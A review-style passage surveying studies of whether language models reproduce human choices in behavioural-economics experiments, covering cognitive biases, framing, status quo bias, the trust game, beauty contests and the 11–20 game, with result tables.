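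Across the four families, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give the human-like answer to a preference question. On belief questions, they were 33 points less likely to give the human-like answer and 41 points more likely to be right. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, but the increase in human-like preference answers was not statistically significant. The size comparison is also harder to interpret, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it came out a year later and scored slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge.

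"Human-like" here means matching the majority human answer, not the distribution of human answers. On the framing pair, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched their choice between the two versions, as the human majority did, in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B never did.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, and that more data and computing power help models correctly answer questions about beliefs, but they did not test either explanation.

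### Forecasts, investments and instructions

Two longer tasks, which only six of the models could take because they involve charts, gave similar but less clear results. In the first, a model was shown 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. Each value was a fraction ρ of the previous value plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect high values to last longer than they do.

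GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made next-step forecasts that implied roughly the true ρ, while smaller models from the same families made the same error as people. The large models also made this error when forecasting five steps ahead. Their next-step forecasts got worse after the researchers told them the formula behind the series, although the same information had not affected people's forecasts in the original experiment.

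In the second task, models saw 1,000 charts of share prices and were asked how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each share. People invest more when the good days stand out visually on the chart. Bini and colleagues report that larger models were more human-like here, because visual prominence had a more positive effect on their investments than on those of smaller models. However, the effect was negative for most of the smaller models. When the regression estimates are added together, the total effect is positive only for Claude 3 Opus. It is still slightly negative for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these two were closer to people than their smaller counterparts were but did not share the human tendency.

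Instructions changed the answers only slightly. Asking a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered that share by 4 points on preference questions and made no clear difference on belief questions.

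Longer instructions did not work better. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points compared with the one-sentence instruction. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. The summary also describes how people answer such questions, which may have made human-like answers more likely.

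### Newer models

On belief questions, later models have mostly kept moving towards the correct answer. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 90 sick people and 990 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. People often neglect the low base rate and give a much higher figure. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave problems with these numbers to models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and their direct answers were almost exactly right.

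Even the small Qwen3-8B did well on these clearly laid-out textbook problems. But in a pilot with four problems told as stories, its answers were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Correct answers to the textbook versions may therefore depend on recognising the type of problem.

People also commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 58.5% of human judgements and 18.8% of GPT-5's contained this error.

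Some recent models still make errors of belief such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a confirmation effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and no detectable effect in Claude Opus 5.

The trend towards human-like answers on preferences has not carried over to reasoning models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 Americans choose between lotteries. They varied the order of the options, whether the options were worded as gains or losses, and whether participants read the odds or saw a list of past outcomes. They calculated how closely each model's choices across all these versions matched those of the human participants and those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff.

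Leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser, while models built for conversation correlated below 0.5. None of the leading models closely matched the human participants, and the highest correlation with human responses was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The conversational models were also much more sensitive than the human participants to whether choices were worded as gains or losses. The human participants resembled the reasoning models in this respect.

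Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found similar framing effects in six models that answered without extended reasoning. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Other versions describe the same outcomes as losses. Across four scenarios, loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 79 in Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. Among students who had read little or no extra information, the difference was 19 points. The comparison with students is rough because they saw different topics in the two wordings and always saw the loss wording last.

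When the models could read up to four cards of further detail, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o mini's was still 66. Most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble, so they may have reduced GPT-4.1's gap partly by pushing it towards the safe option under either wording.

Kraishan (2026), however, found in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* that reasoning models were no less prone to such effects than their non-reasoning counterparts. Seven models answered 30 questions about business decisions, each with and without a manipulation that should not affect the answer. Estimates moved towards an irrelevant number, as people's do, but gain and loss wording moved answers in the opposite direction from people's. This is weaker evidence about framing than Ge and colleagues' experiment, because there were only five questions for each bias and some models did little reasoning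 (GPT-5.1 used under 120 tokens per answer). The tasks also differ, since a lottery has an expected payoff to calculate and a business decision on a rating scale usually does not.

### Status quo bias in conversation

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had models simulate particular people who had talked to a chatbot, whereas the models in the experiments above answered for themselves. The 1,100 human participants first answered either easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music, or harder ones that required keeping track of several artists' fees and ratings. Each then made one of three decisions, about a safety budget, an investment or a college job. Some chose between two neutral options, while for others one of the options was the status quo.

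Status quo bias is a preference for the current option because it is current. After the easy conversation, 51% chose to spend 60% of the budget on car safety when that was the existing split, compared with 14% when the existing split was even. Of the people who already worked at College A, 70% chose to stay, while 53% of those at College B chose to move to College A. The harder conversation did not reliably change the bias.

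For each participant, a model received the person's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision. One prompt described the model as a participant, another instructed it to answer naturally as a human, and a third instructed it to be highly susceptible to biases. The table compares the results after the easy conversation using Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The maximum, 3.14, would mean that everyone chose an option when it was the status quo and nobody chose it when it was not.

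| Decision | People | GPT-4.1, "participant" | GPT-4.1, "naturally" | GPT-4.1, "biased" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Pilli and Nallur give GPT-4.1 a perfect score with the first two prompts because it showed a significant bias in exactly the scenarios where they found one in people. The score doesn't account for the size of the bias. In the job scenario, nearly every simulated professor stayed in their current job, while the human effect was moderate. The investment result is also uncertain. Pilli and Nallur report no human bias there, but their table of choices shows 74% of people picking the moderate-risk company when it was the status quo and 22% when it was not, which would be a large bias.

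Predictions for individuals were weak. GPT-4.1's best precision was 0.685, and it fell only slightly when the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text. Based on the published counts, always predicting the more common choice in each condition would have been right for about 70% of participants. The newer GPT-5 predicted individuals' choices less well than GPT-4.1 with the first two prompts, and with the plainest prompt it reproduced none of the group effects.

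Preferring the status quo can be reasonable, for example when changing jobs would mean moving across the country. Jhang removed such reasons by stating that the status quo label was random and that switching cost nothing, and then found no reliable effect of the label on which option newer models judged better.

### Correct answers, with and without other players

"Bias tasks" are therefore of two kinds. The disease question has a correct answer, and stronger models tend to give it, which makes them poorer substitutes for people who get it wrong. A choice between a sure $500 and a gamble has no single correct answer, because expected utility theory requires only that choices be consistent. On such choices, conversational models often exaggerate the human pattern, while reasoning models mostly maximise the expected payoff. A benchmark that averages over both kinds of task can give a middling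 score to a model that doesn't resemble people on either.

Training that rewards correct answers may similarly affect play in games, where GPT-5 mini's ultimatum offers were already close to the textbook solution. But the best move in a game depends on the other players, unlike the chance of disease after a positive test, which is 8.3% whatever anyone else believes. In the beauty contest, such training could push a model towards the equilibrium of 0 or towards about 24, which would have won in Nagel's first round. To choose 24, the model would need accurate beliefs about what people will guess.

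## The trust game

In the trust game, the first mover (the sender) chooses how much to give up. The second mover (the returner) receives three times that amount and may keep all of it. The sender therefore has to predict the behavior of one person, rather than a crowd as in the beauty contest.

### When sending pays

Suppose the sender starts with $10 and sends *x*, and the returner gives back a share *r* of the tripled money. The sender gets 3*rx* back and ends with

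10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*.

Sending money is profitable if *r*, the share the returner gives back of what they receive, is above one third. A sender who sends all $10 ends with $7.50 if the returner gives back 25%, $11.10 at the human average of 37%, and $15 at 50%. Someone who cares only about expected earnings should therefore send everything if they expect *r* to be above one third and nothing if they expect it to be below. This threshold is only about four percentage points below the human average.

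People send about half on average, so they must have other motives. One is caution. Suppose half of returners keep everything and the other half give back 74%, an average of 37%. Sending $10 then leaves the sender with either nothing or $22.20. A cautious sender who values a sum of money by its square root does best by sending about $1.80. Another motive is generosity, which increases the amount sent. Each dollar sent costs the sender $1 and gives the returner $3, so a sender who values the returner's dollar at more than a third of their own will send everything even if they expect nothing back.

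Researchers isolate generosity by again using a dictator game, this time with a tripled gift. They isolate risk by having a random device make the returner's decision at known odds, so the sender faces the same risk without having to trust anyone.

### What models send

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, used both kinds of comparison. They had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models play as 53 invented people, each with a name, age, job and background. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 of its $10 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator version. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people sent $6.00 and $3.60.

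Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's trust is closely aligned with people's. People and GPT-4 sent similar amounts on average in the trust game, but the chance of getting something back added $2.40 to what people sent and only $0.60 to what GPT-4 sent. GPT-4 would have given away most of that money even with no chance of a return. Some small models showed no such increase. Llama2-13b sent no more in the trust game than in the dictator game, and the small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested sent far less.

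Attitudes to risk do not explain GPT-4's transfers either. People were more willing to bet on another person (54%) than on a gamble with the same 46% chance of a good outcome (29%). GPT-4 showed the same preference more strongly (72% and 21%). In another game, both players got $10 if the sender did not trust the partner. If the sender did, both got $15 when the partner honoured that trust, and the sender got $8 when the partner did not. Trusting therefore earns more on average once the chance of an honest partner exceeds about 29%. GPT-4's willingness to trust rose with this chance much as people's did, while Vicuna-13b's did not.

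*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also reports no difference between people and other chatbots of that period (ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard) in the share sent in a single round.

Later models vary much more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found trust indices from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model's developer explained more of the variation in trust and cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. GPT-4's human-like average in 2024 therefore does not reliably predict how much another model will send.

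The objective in the prompt can matter just as much. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models send money for ten rounds to a program that always returned the same percentage. The table shows how much the models earned when told to maximise profit, as a fraction of what a sender who knew the program's rule could have earned.

| Sender | Program returns 0% | Program returns 50% | Program returns 100% |
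|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A sender who never sends anything keeps $100 over the ten rounds. The most a sender can earn is $100 from a program that returns nothing, $150 from one that returns half and $300 from one that returns everything. Never sending therefore scores 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33 as fractions of those maximums, and o1-mini got exactly these scores. DeepSeek-R1 sent money early on and adjusted to what came back. It lost a little to the program that returned nothing but earned far more than o1-mini from the other two.

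The same models sent money readily when given a different objective. When told to be helpful, o3-mini earned at least 92% of the maximum against all three programs. When told to seek risk, it sent everything in every round, which left it with no money against the program that returned nothing.

### What models return

The returner already knows what the sender has done and, in a single round, does not have to predict what anyone will do next. The choice is similar to a dictator's, except that the returner may want to repay a favour. As in the dictator game, models tend to give more than people do.

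In the single-round game of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, the three chatbots returned between 23% and 32%, compared with 17% for people. These are shares of everything the returner held, including the points they started with. The usual figure of 37% is a share of the tripled money only, which partly explains why it is higher. A returner who starts with $10, receives $15 and gives back $5.55 returns 37% of the tripled money but only 22% of what they hold. When the game was repeated, ChatGPT-4 returned 51% and people returned 34%, but Claude and Bard returned only 17% to 21%.

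Bin Tareaf set a margin of seven percentage points for both trust-game averages, so a model that returned between 30% and 44% could count as human-like. Senders break even at 33%, so a model that returned 31% could pass even though anyone who sent it money would lose some. People who send money to other people gain slightly on average.

When a pair plays repeatedly, the amounts sent and returned also tend to move together. Xie and colleagues ran 16 repeated games between copies of GPT-4 and looked for a pattern they had seen in people: a returned share that stays fairly stable until the last round. They found it in 14 of the 16 games, and in 9 of 16 with GPT-3.5. This stability suggests that GPT-4 returners followed a consistent rule, but it doesn't show that senders had worked out the rule.

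### Trusting people who punish

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested whether GPT-4o agents playing as sender use information about the returner's past the way people do. They copied a two-stage 2016 experiment by Jillian Jordan and colleagues. In the first stage, an observer sees a player refuse to share any of $10 and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. In the second, a newcomer learns whether the observer punished the player, then plays a trust game as sender with the observer as returner.

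People sent more to observers who had punished, and those observers did return more. To reproduce this, Cross and colleagues added components to their agents one at a time. Without personas, every agent punished, so the researchers had no non-punishers for comparison. After they added personas, some agents punished and others didn't. They then added what they call a theory of mind component, which prompts the agent to consider what kind of person its partner is and how that person might respond.

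| | Sent to punishers (%) | Sent to non-punishers (%) | Returned by punishers (%) | Returned by non-punishers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 45 | 45 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, personas only | 48 | 48 | 59 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, personas and theory of mind | 50 | 41 | 55 | 45 |

With personas alone, punishers returned about ten points more than non-punishers, a slightly larger difference than in humans, but senders treated the two alike. Senders favored punishers only with the extra prompt, and the difference was about half as large as in humans. Most of it came from sending less to non-punishers, since the amount sent to punishers hardly changed.

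It is unclear how much the extra prompt reveals about reasoning, because having an agent describe its partner's character strongly suggests that the partner's past behaviour should matter. The prompt may therefore hint at the expected result. The amounts sent by agents also varied much less than those sent by people, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16 percentage points under the full prompt, compared with 37 to 38 among people. Every group in the table returned more than a third on average, so a sender interested only in expected earnings should have sent everything to both punishers and non-punishers.

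Cross and colleagues then used the agents to predict how observers would act if they knew that nobody would learn of their decision, a condition the original experiment had not tested. The share of agents that punished fell from 65% to 49%. This prediction has not yet been tested on people.

### Stated beliefs about who trusts

Language models can state how a person's traits affect trust, for example that open-minded people trust more. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models behave consistently with such statements when they play invented people. The researchers asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B to rank the levels of a trait, such as age, education or openness, by their effect on trust. The same models then played the sender as 50 invented people, and the researchers ranked the levels again by the average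 amount sent.

The table gives the median correlation between the two rankings across nine traits. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| How the researchers asked for the belief | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on trust, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Effect on trust, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
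| Dollars sent in the game | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The models acted on their stated beliefs to some extent. For every model and every way of asking, the order in play matched the stated order for openness but not for education. Explaining the game first did not help, although the explanation specified exactly which behaviour the models were predicting.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. With fifty people split among several levels of education, each group is small, and if education barely affects the amount sent, the order of the group averages means little. Chance is less likely to explain the errors in the size of the effects. When the three models predicted dollar amounts, they all overstated by 54 to 56 percentage points how much of the variation in transfers openness explained.

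Mannekote and colleagues also put each model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. The correlation between beliefs and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When they supplied altered beliefs instead, the correlation never exceeded 0.40. Economists therefore cannot rely on these models to follow an instruction to simulate, say, a population in which older people trust more.

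The models were no better at predicting their own later moves. They forecast what they would send over six rounds to a partner who returned a fixed amount each round ($1, $3 or $5). In most cases, the error grew the further ahead they forecast. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be more consistent, but they did not test any.

### Wrong beliefs or unused beliefs

A model playing the sender may behave differently from people because it predicts the other player's return inaccurately, or because it predicts the return roughly correctly but doesn't act on the prediction. To tell which, researchers have to measure the model's prediction separately from its transfer.

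In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured the expectations of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the next returner would give back. They then generated five new exchanges from its answer, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times. Each answer mixes the evidence with the model's prior expectation, so the influence of the starting point fades. If the prior is 37% and counts for a quarter of each answer, a run that starts at 90% moves on average to 77%, then to 67%, and is very close to 37% after 20 rounds.

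GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution of returns. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people make. Sending breaks even at a return of 33%, so even a modest underestimate can make it look unprofitable. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two types of returner. The human distribution that Yan and colleagues used has a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points, about half that of the individual returns in Jordan's experiment. It probably describes how averages differ between experiments, so matching it is better evidence that a model predicts the average person's return than that it captures the variety among people.

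The profit-maximising senders in Li and colleagues' study are the clearest case of a wrong belief. In its written reasoning, o1-mini treated the ten-round game as a single round and assumed that the returner would keep everything. It sent nothing, which is consistent with this reasoning. A sender who never sends anything also never sees a return that could correct the mistake.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can hold a reasonable expectation and not act on it. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and forum threads that described chatbot users as mostly helping others (the prosocial version) or mostly exploiting them (the antisocial version). They had each version play the sender and asked it, in a separate query, how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10.

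With no information about the partner's past, the prosocial version expected more back than the antisocial version and sent more, both to people and to chatbot users. When the partner was a chatbot user with a record of ten generous returns, both versions expected about $15 back, a clear profit, but the prosocial version sent about $8.60 and the antisocial version only $3.70. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and a partner with no record, the antisocial version expected more back than the prosocial version ($13.20 compared with $12.60) but sent less ($1.10 compared with $3.40).

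Risk aversion alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-32B, because both sent about $9 to a random device with the same generous record. The antisocial version seems to avoid depending on certain partners, regardless of the expected return. It sent 8 cents to a person with a record of exploitation and $7.19 to a device that had returned just as little, even though in both cases any money that did not come back went to the other player.

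A model that seems not to use its belief may therefore have a preference about whom to rely on, as people did in the lottery experiment. The GPT-4o senders that ignored their partners' record of punishing fit the description of an unused belief better, because agents playing the returner already behaved as if punishers were more trustworthy, and adding a single question was enough to make senders take the record into account.

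Each explanation holds for some models. A wrong belief best explains why the profit-maximising reasoning models sent nothing, while the fine-tuned models and the GPT-4o agents had usable information that did not affect how much they sent. The evidence for the second explanation is narrower, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately changed their models' view of people. Yan and colleagues tested ordinary models and measured what the models expected returners to do, but did not have the models play as senders.

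## Guessing what others will choose: the beauty contest and the 11–20 game

Among Nagel's students, a choice of 22 would have come close to winning the beauty contest, while the equilibrium choice of 0 would have missed the target by almost as much as a choice of 50. Playing well therefore takes both the logic to iterate from 50 to 33 to 22 and onwards, and knowledge of where people stop, which a player cannot deduce by logic alone. A model that has only the logic will choose numbers that are too low.

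### Classic contests with models as players

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) reran 16 beauty contests from five published experiments with five models in place of the human participants. Each model played each contest 50 times, each time in a fresh session and without feedback. The prompt gave the rules, described the opponents, and told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as them.

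The table covers the six contests with exact human averages. The target column shows the human average multiplied by the contest's fraction, which is roughly the number that would have won against those people. The column is blank for two-player contests, where the lower number always wins.

| Opponents | Fraction | People | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
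|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 students | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 17 students | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| 17 economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| 17 people at game theory conferences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 economics student | 2/3 | 35.6 | – | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
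| 1 person at a decision-making conference | 2/3 | 21.7 | – | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

In 27 of the 30 comparisons, the model's average was significantly lower than people's. The three exceptions all involve GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini playing against conference audiences. These three results are uncertain because the tests treat the human average as exact, although it also comes from a sample.

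Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models play in a more sophisticated way than people, but this did not always bring a model closer to winning. Llama 4 Maverick chose the lowest numbers throughout, and against Nagel's students its average of 2.8 was almost 22 points below the target. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned fewer steps ahead, and its average was the closest to the target in three of the four large groups. GPT-4o classified 61% of Llama's written explanations as reasoning all the way to the equilibrium, compared with 2% of Claude's.

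All five models responded sensibly to changes in the rules. They named lower numbers when the target was half the average than when it was two thirds of the average. Like people, they named higher numbers when the target was half the highest number instead of half the average. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.7 to 34.9. People's choices don't differ significantly between targets based on the average and the median, but GPT-4o named 24.3 for the median and 19.2 for the average.

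The models also responded to descriptions of their opponents. One pair of prompts described the opponents as high or low scorers on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. People who score high on it tend to choose lower numbers in the beauty contest. With a target of two thirds of the average, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.4 against high scorers and 24.9 against low scorers, and the other four models also chose lower numbers against high scorers. The reason is unclear because the prompts changed the description of the model's own abilities along with its opponents'. The models may have been responding to cleverer opponents or playing the part of a cleverer person.

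Three further contests described the opponents as angry, sad or neither. In the original experiment, anger made people play less well and sadness had no detectable effect. As expected, the models named higher numbers for angry opponents than for neutral ones. But four of the five also named higher numbers for sad opponents, and GPT-4o's number rose by 7 points for sadness compared with 9 for anger. Gemini and Llama averaged less than 0.1 in the neutral condition, as if those opponents were perfectly rational.

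### Two players and a choice that needs no belief

With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's choice. If they name 20 and 50, the average is 35 and the target is two-thirds of that, 23.3, which is closer to 20. The lower number is always closer to the target, so a player who names 0 wins or ties whatever the other does. Game theorists call 0 a weakly dominant strategy. In a 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose it.

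The models, too, missed that 0 is the best choice in the two-player contests regardless of the opponent. GPT-4o sorted their 500 explanations from these contests and found none that showed why. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini assumed that its single opponent would choose about 50, reasoned from there to 33 and then to 22, and chose 22.

The choices support this finding even without the explanations. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against someone from a conference and 18.7 against a student. The best choice against both is 0, so a model that had found this dominant strategy would have had no reason to change its number.

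o1-preview largely avoided this failure. In Kader and Lee's two-player contest, its choices were almost those of a fully rational player, and none of the other five models came close.

### Why findings about depth conflict

Siting Lu's *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-Based Agents in Beauty Contests* (2024) found that models reason less deeply than people, the opposite of what Alekseenko and colleagues report. Lu tested earlier models against other models over repeated rounds, while Alekseenko and colleagues tested newer models against imaginary people in single rounds.

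Alekseenko and colleagues found that the model, prompt and opponent can each change the result. When they repeated Nagel's two-thirds contest with Llama models of different sizes, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 53.0, no better than picking at random. The 70-billion version averaged 34.1, close to people's 36.7, and the 405-billion version averaged 17.7. A researcher could therefore conclude that Llama reasons less deeply than people, about as deeply, or more deeply, depending on the size tested.

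Wording mattered most for GPT-4o mini. Its average in the same contest rose from 22.2 to 33.5 when the researchers replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. When they instead described the contest as a television show in which players put stones into a pot, Llama 4 Maverick averaged exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 contests.

Llama 4 Maverick chose 0.5 on average against people with high reflection scores and 23.1 against people with low ones. A single average across opponents hides this range. The best choice depends on who else is playing, so a low number against other models is a different result from a low number against students.

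### Contests against recorded human play

The rerun experiments have no winners because the models never played against real opponents. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real contest by placing 20 models in games that people had already played on MobLab. Each model saw the earlier rounds, including their averages, and tried to name the number closest to two thirds of the next round's average. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times.

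In a separate test, the models played a first round with no history, and Huang and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' choices and people's. The table shows both results for nine of the models. Researchers had trained Centaur and Socrates further on data about human behaviour.

| Model | Sessions won (%) | Distance from people's first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 19.5 |
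| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 15.3 |
| Centaur 70B | 4 | 15.7 |
| Socrates (Llama 3 8B, supervised version) | 2 | 10.2 |

Huang and colleagues present the best win rate, 17%, as a sign that the task is hard, but how good that rate is depends on the group size. Leaving ties aside, an average player wins 20% of the time in a group of five, 10% in a group of ten and 5% in a group of twenty. The best models therefore beat chance only if the groups had more than about six players. The researchers removed sessions with non-standard group sizes, but their published prompt leaves the number of players blank, and they report no chance rate.

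Comparisons between the models do not depend on the chance rate. With 1,000 attempts, the margin of error on each win rate is about two percentage points, so GPT-4.1 clearly beat GPT-5.4, even though only GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra probably named 0 almost every time when they had no history to go on. A model that always names 0 has a Wasserstein distance from people equal to the average human choice, because every human number has to move down to 0. Both models' distance was 35.5, the largest in the test and a typical human average in this game.

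Socrates made first choices closer to people's than any other model's, but it won only 2% of its sessions. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would win only at the chance rate.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a particular person's choices. After seeing a person's earlier rounds, most models predicted that person's next number to within 10 to 12 points on average. When they saw only the person's choices in other games, they missed the person's first number by about 20 points or more. Knowing how generous or cautious someone is seems to reveal little about how far that person reasons.

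### The 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 game because it is less famous than the beauty contest, so models are less likely to have memorised the published results. Its rules are also short, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Gao and colleagues interpreted earlier beauty-contest studies, including Lu's, as showing that models reason at least as deeply as people, so they expected models to do well.

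Eight models each played the 11–20 game 1,000 times between February and April 2024. GPT-4 chose 19 shekels every time, Claude 3 Opus chose 19 almost every time, and Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always chose 20. Among the students in Tel Aviv, the most common choice, 17, was also the most profitable, while 19 earned barely more than the safe 20.

GPT-3.5 was the exception among the well-known models. Its average request was 15.5, and its answers were more spread out than people's. Its explanations suggest that the low requests came from confusion rather than deep reasoning. It sometimes asked for 12 because it said a bonus would bring its total to 32, which it called the maximum. The real maximum is 39, for a player who asks for 19 when the other asks for 20. Some explanations from the two Claude models had the rule backwards, with the bonus going to the player who asks for one shekel more.

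Changes to the game confirmed that the models were not reasoning as people do. In one variant, any request below 20 costs the same three shekels. People's choices do not change significantly, but GPT-3.5, which had given a spread of answers in the original game, asked for 19 every time. GPT-4 also stayed at 19, although it had explained its original choice as a way to avoid losses, and in this variant the loss does not grow as the request gets lower. In another variant, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People then ask for 19 more often and reason less deeply overall, while GPT-3.5 moved towards 12.

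Gao and colleagues tried many ways of making the models' answers more like people's. They measured success with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and about 0.69 on their scale when the distributions share no answers.

| Model and remedy | Divergence from the students |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules only | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 0.50 |
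| GPT-4, told that it is a human player | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, rules in Chinese | 0.56 |
| Centaur, rules only | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, with access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, trained further on the students' choices | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the students' choices | 0.01 |

GPT-4 kept asking for 19 when the instructions were changed, and did worse when prompted in Chinese, asking for 20. Worked examples did change the models' answers, but mostly because the models copied them. Claude 3 Opus asked for 17.1 on average after seeing examples of 18, 19 and 20, and for 13.9 after seeing examples of 11, 12 and 13. The examples did not improve its understanding of how people choose.

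Access to the original paper helped more, though GPT-4's answers still differed significantly from the students'. Only GPT-4o with further training passed the statistical test. It was trained on 108 examples that matched the students' choices, along with reasons that Gao and colleagues had reconstructed from the paper. Because the test compared the model with the same answers it had learned from, passing is weak evidence of how it would play a new game. Centaur, which was trained on a wide range of psychology experiments, did better than a model without that training but still failed.

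Part of the gap in depth of reasoning may come from the human benchmark, because the Tel Aviv participants were economics students. Gao and colleagues collected 143 new responses from Americans online, who reasoned less deeply than the students. The models still failed to reproduce the Americans' answers, even when the prompt included each person's age, income, education and other details. Adding these details did not make the models' answers more varied.

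Models can also change while keeping the same name. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always chose 19, although it had nearly always chosen 20 in April. GPT-4 gave the same answer as before.

### Comparing depth across games

A language model that reasons deeply in one game may not do so in another. Kader and Lee tested this by estimating the average number of reasoning steps language models take in three games. They used the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. They collected 100 responses per language model in the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, and 100 sequences of 16 rounds in the third game.

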